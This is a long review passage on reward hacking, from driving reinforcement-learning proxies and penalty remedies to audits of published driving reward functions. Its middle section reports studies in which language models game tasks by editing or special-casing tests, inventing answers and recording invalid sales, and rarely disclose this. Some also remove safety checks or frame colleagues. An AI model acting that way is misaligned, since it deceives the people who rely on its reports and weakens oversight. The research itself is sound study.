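Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the environment. With the harmful proxies, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four cases the change came abruptly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Cars controlled by small networks merge from the ramp, while those controlled by large networks stop on it. Someone who had tested only the small networks would have seen cars merging properly, and would not have predicted from the trend in the scores that larger networks would block the ramp.

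Network size is only a rough measure of ability, so they also tried three others. In the traffic task, they rounded the policy's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the Covid-19 simulation, an agent sets the level of social distancing from test results. Testing more of the population gave the agent better information, but the true reward tended to fall slightly. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. The proxy in that test gives too little weight to smooth movement. It looks harmless in the table, which compares network sizes, so testing a proxy against one measure of ability can miss failures that appear with another.

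It is less clear why blocking the ramp took a large network. Pan and colleagues treat capability as the range of policies that an agent can effectively search, which is wider for larger networks. But stopping is simple enough for a tiny network to represent. Larger networks may have trained better, in which case a small network with a better training method might also have learned to block the ramp. The experiment shows that blocking the ramp was associated with larger networks in this setting, but it doesn't establish a size below which a network is safe.

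Because the true reward may be hard to observe in real traffic, Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could recognise a bad policy without it. They gave each detector a small or medium-sized policy that people had checked and found acceptable. The detector compared this policy's actions with those of an unknown policy and flagged large differences. One measure of a detector's success is how often it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. On the speed proxy at the ramp, three detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 per cent. The best of these scored 88 per cent on the Covid-19 task but only 57 per cent when the traffic proxy had the wrong scope. None of them was reliable across all the tasks.

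### Why almost any proxy can fail

A proxy can correlate well with the true reward and still lead to bad behaviour. Pan and colleagues computed this correlation for these proxies over 30 runs of a policy, both for a policy at the very beginning of training and for one that had reached its highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, even where training on the proxy did harm. It was somewhat lower after training but still high.

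In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Laidlaw and colleagues report that this requires the proxy to be the true reward up to scaling. A formula that awards ten points wherever the true reward awards one would qualify, but it wouldn't help a designer who can't write down the true reward.

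The requirement is so strict because it covers every possible policy. Suppose the true objective counts every second of delay equally, but the proxy counts a second on the ramp as only half a second. A policy that saves the motorway cars 6 seconds in total and delays the ramp cars by 10 adds 4 seconds of delay overall. On the proxy it counts as an improvement of 1 second, because 6 − 5 = 1. Raising the weight from a half to nine tenths would close this loophole but leave a smaller one, since a policy that saves 6 seconds and adds 6.5 on the ramp would still look slightly better. Any difference in weights leaves a loophole as long as some policy can make such a trade. A proxy can be safe if the cars have only a few options, such as merging early or merging late, and none of them improves the proxy score while increasing the total delay.

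Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, predicts this kind of failure, but it doesn't say what made the measure good in the first place, or how far optimisation can go before the measure breaks down. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition that makes both points precise. They assume that designers have some ordinary behaviour in mind when they choose a proxy, and they call this the base policy. In the traffic task, it is the standard formula for human driving. A proxy counts as reasonable if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that come up under the base policy. Reward hacking then means that a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

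J(π, R) < J(π₀, R)

Here π is the trained policy, π₀ is the base policy, R is the true reward and J is the expected return.

Average speed passes the test for a reasonable proxy in the ramp example, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when simulated cars drive like people. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the same two objectives, the only negative one among those they tested. The results are compatible because Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over runs of policies in training, while Laidlaw and colleagues measured it under human-like driving. People hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic includes almost no cases in which a high average speed coincides with a very long commute. Such cases become common only once an agent starts optimising for high average speed.

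The definition also excludes cases that people might not want to call hacking. If a designer rewarded long commutes, the agent would produce terrible traffic, but this wouldn't be hacking because the reward was never a reasonable proxy. A policy that improves slightly on human driving but misses better solutions isn't hacking either. However, the verdict depends on the choice of base policy. If the base policy is very bad driving, a policy that wastes a lot of people's time could still count as a success.

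### Staying close to a trusted driver

If a proxy works for ordinary driving and fails elsewhere, one remedy is to let the agent improve on ordinary driving without moving too far from it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how much can go wrong. Let g be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and G the gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

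G ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. It is zero if they behave identically and grows quickly when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does. Suppose the human-like base policy spends 1 per cent of its time standing on the ramp, and the new policy spends half its time there but otherwise drives the same way. The divergence is then about 24. With a correlation of 0.6, the formula guarantees a true improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds almost four standard deviations. If the divergence were only 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation would guarantee a true gain of (1 − 0.8) / 0.6, or a third of a standard deviation.

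The resulting training method subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward, and the penalty increases with the divergence. Developers of language models already use a related penalty, which compares the actions two policies would choose in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for long tasks, because small changes in action can add up. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step leaves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Their penalty therefore also compares how often each policy reaches each situation. They estimate the difference by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

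The table shows true rewards, where numbers closer to zero are better. Each is the median of five training runs, and the traffic and insulin rewards are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Covid-19 policy | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
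| Proxy with a penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic task, training on average speed alone did about 25 times worse than human-like driving. With the new penalty, training on the same flawed proxy did better than human-like driving and achieved more than four fifths of the improvement from training on the true reward. The simpler penalty on actions did nearly as well, so the traffic task is weak evidence for the more complicated method. The insulin task is better evidence, because the action penalty failed to improve on the base policy while the new penalty produced a large gain. In the Covid-19 task, the new penalty prevented the worst outcome but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

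These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the best true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. The theorem also needs the correlation r, and estimating it requires true rewards for at least a sample of ordinary behaviour. The theorem guarantees that an improvement has occurred if the right-hand side of the formula is above zero, but it doesn't guarantee that any improvement is possible. The penalty measures only the distance from the base policy, so the method also discourages good ideas that nobody has tried. A new way of merging that helps everyone would look just as unfamiliar as a blockade.

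### Training against the worst plausible objective

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the same definition further. The proxy and its correlation with the true reward don't determine what the true reward is, since many different reward functions would have the same correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng consider all of them and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst one. They solved this problem exactly and obtained a better guarantee, which in the notation used above is

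G ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

In the invented example with a correlation of 0.6, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.33 to 0.6 standard deviations.

They also found a practical weakness in the earlier method. In theory, the penalty becomes enormous if a policy does something the base policy never does, but policies trained with this method still did such things occasionally because the second network had too little training to detect them. Training that network longer reduced the problem.

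On the traffic task, however, the robust method did worse on average than the earlier method. Its true reward was −750, against −666 for the earlier method and −1,004 for the base policy in the paper's version of the task. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the gaps between cars, reached −675. The robust method's advantage is in the worst case. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, its worst-case score was about −268, against about −51,000 for the earlier method with a corresponding penalty. The base policy, which drives like a human, scores 0 on this scale, so even the robust policy was not guaranteed to beat it, though it did on the true reward.

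The result also depended heavily on the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in the traffic task. The robust method beat the base policy on the true objective at only two of them, 0.3 and 0.4. The earlier method did so at seven, but the comparison is less informative because the nine values correspond to a fairly narrow range of penalties for that method. Liu and colleagues selected 0.3 by comparing worst-case scores, without using the true reward, so a designer could do the same. They acknowledge that neither method has a principled way to choose the value when the correlation is unknown. They suggest, among other things, measuring the true reward for a sample of ordinary behaviour and estimating the correlation from it. This seems feasible for traffic, since commute times are easy to record, but a city that can record them could also use them as the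 objective instead of using average speed as a proxy.

### Adding limits

The other main remedy is constrained training, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping some unwanted quantity within a limit set by the designer. On the ramp, the designer could require that no car wait longer than a minute. This rules out a permanent blockade, but the agent may still hold each car for just under a minute if doing so increases its reward.

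The designer also has to know which quantity to limit. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints shift the difficulty from writing a good reward to choosing the right limits and weights. They are right, but a limit can be easier to write than a complete objective. People who can't say how much a minute of delay on the ramp is worth can still agree that nobody should wait there forever. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard document that can help in finding such limits, because it records what a system optimises and what else its operators watch. Its example for a motorway traffic controller lists both the average time vehicles spend in an area and the longest time any single vehicle spends there. A stuck car would show up in the longest time even if the average speed looked excellent.

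Some weak experimental evidence supports constraints. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The proxy counted the squares that did not look dirty to a sensor, and the true reward counted the pieces of dirt the robot took to a bin. An agent trained on the proxy covered two pieces of dirt with rugs and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for still carrying some at the end. An agent trained with this penalty earned the same proxy reward and delivered two of the four pieces without covering any.

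Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated the gaming. But the agent finished its run still carrying a piece of dirt, which counts as gaming under the penalty's definition. The penalty was also a fixed deduction, so the agent could still break the rule and accept the loss. A strict limit on penalised acts would have given a guarantee in this small world, because the proxy gain over a run always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised acts. If the rules allow at most one such act, deliveries can fall short of the proxy gain by at most one.

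Half of every training batch for the new agent came from demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its true performance fell back towards that of the agent without the penalty. The penalty probably wasn't enough without the demonstrations, because carrying dirt to a bin takes a long series of steps that the agent would rarely discover by chance. Osei tested a single layout and wrote the penalty for tricks that were already known. Similarly, a limit on waiting time would help at the ramp because someone has already seen the cars stop there.

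## Reasoning models that game their tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the agent steering the boat in CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people intended the game to go, so it could not have known that its designers wanted it to finish the race. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, contrasts this agent with modern language models, which can describe the behaviour their designers want and explain why certain tricks are undesirable. These models still game their tasks, so ignorance cannot be the only cause of specification gaming.

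A model may game a task because it fails to infer what the user wants. It may infer this correctly but pursue a high score anyway, because its training rewarded high scores. Or the instructions may be so unclear that a reasonable person could have read them the same way. A better understanding of people would fix only the first problem. Here, a model counts as knowing an intention if it can state it correctly, regardless of its internal workings.

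### Eight tasks with a loophole

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unwanted. It uses them mainly to test reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
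| Customer service | Sharing a link for rating the conversation less often with rude customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than a similar email about another product |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Easy coding problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong result |
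| Hard coding problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice: answers | Picking a wrong answer that, according to the prompt, will score highly |
| Multiple choice: actions | Picking an undesirable action that earns a high reward |

In the sales setting, the model plays a sales representative on the last day of the quarter. It is $45,000 short of its quota, and the only valid sale is worth about $30,000. To reach the quota, it has to record something it shouldn't, such as a colleague's sale or one that the customer has not yet confirmed. In the data entry setting, the model has to summarise three articles, but one of the files is empty. A checking program, which the model can read, accepts any text of the right length. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the program and made up a summary of the missing article.

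The score in the customer service and email settings is the difference between two rates. A model that withheld the link from 40 per cent of rude customers and 10 per cent of friendly ones would score 30 per cent. Negative differences count as zero, so an impartial model can score slightly above zero by chance but never below it. The email setting fits the definition of specification gaming less well than the others, because the prompt mentions no score that hiding the email would raise.

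The models included Grok 4 from xAI, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, two Gemini models from Google, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic. All of them gamed their tasks at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. Average rates were highest for the easy coding problems, the multiple-choice questions with a high-scoring wrong answer, and the sales task. All these companies have released newer models since, so the ranking is weak evidence about their current products.

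### One model, three measurements

Gaming also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup.

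METR normally counts attempts in which the model games the task as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding these attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving out such attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says that it changed no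 conclusions as a result. A company that chooses between versions of its driving software by their test results would have a similar problem scoring a version that gamed the tests.

### Knowing what the user wants

In its 2025 tests, METR asked o3 whether a plan it had just produced for bypassing a programming task matched what the user intended. The model answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its actions did match what the user wanted, so it may have behaved this way partly because it failed to infer the user's intention. The question also came after the plan, so it may have led the model to consider that intention for the first time.

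Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave newer models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, for example, the program had to recognise palindromes while ignoring capitalisation and punctuation, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told the models to follow the specification and not to change the tests, but also that a task counted as accepted when all tests passed. A model cheated if it changed the tests or wrote code that made an exception for the faulty one.

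Five models each went through 120 episodes. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent. These three models recognised the conflict between the test and the specification in their reasoning in 95 per cent of cases, but clearly disclosed it in only 27 per cent. Most of the cheating therefore can't have come from failing to notice the conflict.

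Ozer and Nti had also asked the models what they would do in workplace dilemmas. When answering as themselves, seven models chose a shortcut in only 1 of 700 cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Its answers did not predict how it would behave in the programming tasks.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a weak tendency for models to game their tasks more when they reason more. If models gamed because they hadn't thought enough about what the user wants, more reasoning should reduce gaming. All six models with adjustable reasoning gamed more often at the high setting than at the low one, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models complicate this finding because their rates were highest, or tied for highest, with no reasoning.

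Knowing how to satisfy an evaluator doesn't always lead to gaming either. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a version of Llama 3 scored highest in its group on a measure of how well it could predict what the evaluator would accept, but it exploited the evaluator less often than the other models trained to follow instructions.

Models that understand people better can find it easier to exploit them. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained eleven fairly small language models on ratings from simulated users. Half of the users gave high ratings to answers that pleased them but would harm them in the long run. In one setting, the model acted as a life coach, and its prompt described which users were insecure and easily persuaded. Larger models targeted these users with harmful encouragement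 less than smaller models did (the correlation with size was −0.84). In two other settings, the model had to infer what users wanted to hear from how they wrote, and larger models exploited users more (correlations of 0.81 and 0.72). Further experiments traced the reversal partly to these implicit cues and partly to the role the model was playing. The larger models were presumably better at recognising whom they could please.

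### Training that rewards the score

A model receives no reward during testing, so it can't be learning to game the test while taking it. METR treats cheating in its tests as evidence of what the model learned in training. To examine this, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. Developers had made the second model in each pair by training the first with reinforcement learning, which included mathematics and coding problems whose answers software can check.

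In all four pairs, the second model gamed its tasks more often than the first, by between 32 and 170 per cent. These increases are relative, so a 170 per cent increase would raise a rate of 10 per cent to 27 per cent. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. Across the pairs, the rate rose by an average of 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

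These results support the idea that models learn to pursue scores, but gaming also depends on ability. Before the additional training, some models made too little progress on the harder tasks to have a chance to exploit them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the training of the leading commercial models, so they could not tell whether those models had earned rewards for similar exploits or had picked up a general style of reasoning that makes gaming more likely. Anthropic attributes Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code to fit particular tests at least partly to training that rewarded it.

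*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, isolates the effect of the reward better. It compared two copies of a model related to o3-mini that had trained on the same kinds of programming tasks with different graders. The copy with a weak grader, which didn't detect when the model altered the tests, cheated about 80 per cent of the time by the end of training, while the copy with a stricter grader almost never tried to cheat.

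Wang and colleagues then looked for changes in behaviour outside programming. Neither copy gave malicious answers to a standard set of 44 questions. But the copy trained with the weak grader more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have. This false confidence increased during its training and decreased during the other copy's. The copy with the weak grader was also more likely to remove safety checks that interfered with its objective. The comparison covers two training runs, so it shows that a gameable reward can have wider effects but not how large they usually are.

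In more recent experiments, learning to cheat on one kind of task made a model behave worse on others, and a simple change to the prompt prevented this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained an open model, Llama 3.3, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. As the model learned to cheat, it became more willing to misbehave in other settings, for example by framing a colleague for misconduct in a simulated company. In other runs, they told the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to.

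The lasting effect therefore depended on whether the model was breaking a rule when it earned its reward, which suggests that the model took the rule into account. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested.

Training for high scores doesn't make cheating inevitable. The Claude models that Ozer and Nti tested never cheated, although they faced the same contradictory tests as the other models. This result doesn't show which part of the training explains the difference, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that every capable reasoning model will exploit a loophole it notices.

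### Unclear instructions

Some of these tasks leave room for an honest misunderstanding. The standard prompt in the sales setting calls the quota the model's "top priority" and asks it to "avoid" large discounts. A human employee might conclude that a large discount was acceptable if it was the only way to reach the quota. When a stricter prompt said that the model must never give such discounts or record another person's sale, the rate of gaming dropped to almost zero.

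Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some ambiguities, but point out that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the task, which suggests that the tests measure something about the models. This is a fair point, but it does not show that the intended reading was the only reasonable one.

To test the effect of clearer wording, Ozer and Nti added a sentence to the instructions saying that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. Seven models then went through 280 episodes without cheating, including one that had previously cheated in every episode. The models had mostly recognised the conflict before this change, but the original instructions did not say how to resolve it. Ambiguity may therefore explain much of the cheating in this experiment. It does not explain why the models so rarely disclosed the conflict, since someone who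 believes that the tests should take priority has no reason not to mention it.

Clear instructions were not enough to prevent cheating on harder tasks. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, also gave models programming tasks with contradictory tests. On short problems, a strict instruction to stop and report faulty tests reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 per cent to 1 per cent, while o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time. On larger tasks taken from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time despite a strict instruction. When the model could end a task by flagging it for a human, the rate fell to 9 per cent. This option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1.

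Letting models leave something undone also worked well in the data entry setting. After Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the models to skip any impossible task, Grok 4 invented an answer in 7 per cent of runs and every other model in fewer than 3 per cent. A similar option worked less well in the coding settings. Instructions that forbade the specific exploit reduced gaming in nearly all the models, but an ordinary user often would not know which exploit to forbid. More general instructions can fail. On one task, METR found that telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference.

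### A car that understands people

None of these experiments involved driving, but they give less reason to expect that a car would stop exploiting its objective once it understood what people wanted. In a car with a separate planner, that understanding has no effect unless it changes the cost function. An onboard language model could explain why nobody wants to wait on a motorway ramp forever, but the planner would still pick the trajectory with the lowest cost. If a single network both interprets the scene and drives, its understanding could influence its actions more directly, but if its training rewards a flawed measure of risk, it may learn to optimise that measure even when it could describe what the designers intended.

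The experiments also suggest some remedies, though these are harder to apply on the road. Clear priorities helped the language models, but a car's designers would have to decide in advance how to rank safety, progress and the interests of other road users when they conflict. Letting the model give up also helped, but stopping a car in traffic does more harm than giving up on a coding task. Developers would also need to test the car in situations where it can score higher by exploiting its objective, because a system's ability to describe correctly what people want is poor evidence of how it will drive.

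## Published reward functions for driving, and how many crashes they accept

A reward function is a formula, so anyone can test it before training any software by calculating what it awards for a safe trip, a crash and a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues did this for published research on reinforcement learning for driving. They surveyed 19 papers, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten closely and wrote to the researchers about details the papers had left out.

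These ten reward functions were written for research, mostly on simulated cars, and one was for a racing game. They do not show what any company uses on public roads. The papers had passed peer review at good venues, and most of the reward functions that allowed the comparison give a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash than to not driving at all.

### The eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first five in the table has a problem, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

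| Check | What the designer looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers had such rewards, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preferences | A worse drive that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 reward functions failed |
| Indifference point | A tolerance for crashes that people would not accept | All 9 failed |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits that increase the return | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
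| Missing attributes | Outcomes that the reward ignores | All 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count given |
| Trial and error | Weights tuned until the agent behaves well | All 8 groups that described their process did this |
| Incomplete description | Details missing from the paper | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake other vehicles or keep the steering straight. These habits can make driving worse. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten closely examined papers used shaping, and none of them separated it from the real objective. Shaping in the form described by Ng, Harada and Russell leaves the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight papers discussed whether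 its own shaping did.

Redundant attributes can be hard to spot. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards a simulated car for the distance it covers along its lane and, separately, for its speed. At 80 kilometres per hour the car collects twice as much speed reward per step as at 40, but it takes half as many steps to reach its destination, so the total for the trip is the same. Without discounting, the speed reward is therefore a second reward for distance. It favours faster driving only if later rewards count for less or the run has a time limit.

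Designing a reward by trial and error is harder to criticise, because designers have to look at what their agents do. Knox and colleagues accept it when the agent's behaviour teaches the designer what the objective should be. They worry that designers fit the weights to one algorithm and a short training run, and then probably train the final agent for longer. In the merging experiment, cars merged properly until their networks were large enough to learn the blockade, so a reward that works in short test runs may fail with a stronger agent.

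### A crash halfway, or no drive at all

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a run in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They presume that all stakeholders would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions allow this comparison, and in the remaining task a collision appears to be impossible. The table gives their estimates of the returns for both runs, and the return for a safe arrival.

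| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection with a blocked view | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| City driving, original CARLA reward | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| City driving, learning partly from human drivers | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| City driving, with a separate motion planner | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
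| City driving from camera images | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Motorway | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |

Only the first two reward functions rate the parked car above the crash. (For the crowd task, the paper's appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, but its formula and its final result both fit about −2,342.)

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator that many researchers use. The reward function in the original CARLA paper gives one point per metre of progress. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route has earned 500 points for distance and 3 for increasing its speed. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane and, as Knox and colleagues read the formula, 0.00002 points for wrecking the car completely. In a system that learns partly from human drivers, the car earns points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour, ten times a second. It loses 100 points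 for hitting a pedestrian, which is what it earns in a sixth of a second at 60 kilometres per hour.

Penalties for standing still can also make a crash score better than staying parked. The car with the separate motion planner loses about 10 points for every second it stays parked, mainly because it is below its target speed. After six minutes it has lost thousands of points, while a collision loses it only 50.

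A policy that maximised one of these rewards would still have a reason to avoid crashing, because safe arrival scores highest in every row and a crash normally ends the run, so the car loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. The figures therefore do not mean that the trained cars sought out crashes. But the deterrent weakens towards the end of the trip. Ten metres from its destination, a car with the original CARLA reward loses only about 12 points by crashing. And if the car can't drive safely, for instance in thick fog, setting off still scores higher under the formula than staying put.

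Knox and colleagues calculated these returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted rewards during training. Discounting tends to make distant crashes matter even less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a penalty 30 seconds away counts for about 5 per cent of its full value.

### Where driving and parking break even

A reward function can rank the parked car correctly and still score driving above staying parked when the car crashes often. Knox and colleagues calculate the crash rate at which a reward function scores driving and staying parked equally, which they call the indifference point.

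Let S be the return for a successful trip, C the return for a trip that ends in a crash and P the return for staying parked. If a share p of the trips succeed and the rest end in a crash, driving and parking are equally good when

P = p × S + (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives

p = (P − C) / (S − C)

For every trip that ends in a crash, there are then p / (1 − p) successful trips, which simplifies to (P − C) / (S − P). A successful trip covers the full distance d, and a trip with a crash covers half of it. The distance driven per crash is therefore

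((P − C) / (S − P) + 0.5) × d

Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points if it succeeds and −50 if it ends in a crash, and staying parked earns nothing. The formula gives (50 / 100 + 0.5) × 10 = 10, so this reward function accepts one crash every 10 kilometres. We can check this with one successful trip and two that crash halfway. The car gains 100 points and loses 100, which equals the zero it would earn by staying parked, and it has two crashes in 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 kilometres.

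If the designer wants no more than one crash per million kilometres, the car needs 99,999.5 successful trips for every crash, so the crash penalty has to be 9,999,950 points. The penalty also depends on the length of the trip. If the designer awards the same 100 points for a one-kilometre trip, the penalty has to be ten times as large.

Adding a penalty for staying parked raises the crash rate at which driving still scores better than parking. In the original example, a 40-point penalty makes the two score equally at one crash every 5.7 kilometres. If the penalty is more than 50 points, driving scores better even when a crash is certain.

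The published reward for the intersection task has the same effect. The car gains 1 point for getting across, loses 10 for a collision and loses 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that driving scores the same as staying parked when the car crashes once for about every five successful crossings, or once every 110 metres. If a parked car lost no points for time, the figure would be about 260 metres. The reward for driving through a crowd is the strictest of the nine, with a break-even point of one crash every 1.02 kilometres.

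For comparison, they estimated how often drunk 16 to 17-year-olds crash in the United States. They multiplied the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37, an estimate of how many times more likely a crash is when the driver is over the common legal limit for alcohol. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions accepts about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as they estimated for these drivers.

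Differences in what is being compared could plausibly explain part of the factor of 2,000, but hardly all of it. Police never hear of many minor collisions, whereas a simulator can register every touch. The tasks also involve a difficult manoeuvre within 20 or 40 metres, while teenagers drive many of their kilometres on easy roads. Knox and colleagues warn against applying real-world safety standards to the racing game.

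An indifference point describes the trade-offs in the reward formula, not how often a trained car crashes. Those trade-offs still apply once the car is moving. In the invented example, the car scores 150 points less for a crash than for a safe arrival. If the designer adds a penalty of one point per minute, a risky shortcut that saves three minutes raises the car's expected score as long as it increases the probability of a crash by less than 2 percentage points. With the 10-million-point crash penalty, the limit is about 3 in 10 million.

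To avoid guessing such weights, Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in money, which makes the trade-off explicit. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If a 10-kilometre trip were worth $20 to everyone concerned, driving would break even with staying parked at one death per 580,000 trips, or 5.8 million kilometres. Breaking even is a minimum standard, and a regulator might reasonably demand much safer driving.

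### Why large penalties keep a learner parked

A designer can't simply set the penalty to 10 million and start training. Suppose a learner has improved until it crashes on only one trip in 10,000. On average, each trip then earns just under 100 points for arriving and loses about 1,000 for crashes, so driving scores about −900, while parking scores 0. Staying parked is the right choice for a driver this unreliable, but the car has to drive to become more reliable.

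Researchers have observed learners that stop moving, although under a simpler reward. *DriveMind* (2025) compares its driving system, which uses vision-language models in training, with agents that receive −1 for a collision and nothing otherwise. One of these agents ended up driving at close to zero speed. With no reward for progress, standing still is optimal whatever the size of the penalty. Another agent in the comparison, which received rewards for moving forward as well as large safety penalties, did drive, but often too cautiously.

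Many designers respond by discouraging the car from standing still. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that use CARLA. It lists 11 in which a run ends if the car doesn't move for some time, commonly 30 to 60 seconds, and notes that some designers penalise a stationary car directly. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) has a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling and a base penalty of 5 for a collision. Such measures encourage a car to set off, but as the invented example showed, lowering the score for parking also raises the crash risk at which driving still scores better than parking.

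Knox and colleagues prefer that the designer base the true crash penalty on how much risk would be acceptable in the real world, start training with a much lower penalty, and raise it as the car improves. In the example, a policy that crashes on one trip in 100 scores the same as staying parked when the penalty is 9,900 points. Once the policy crashes on only one trip in 1,000, the penalty can rise to nearly 99,900 without making parking the better option. Because the lower penalty is only temporary shaping, the best policy under the final objective stays the same.

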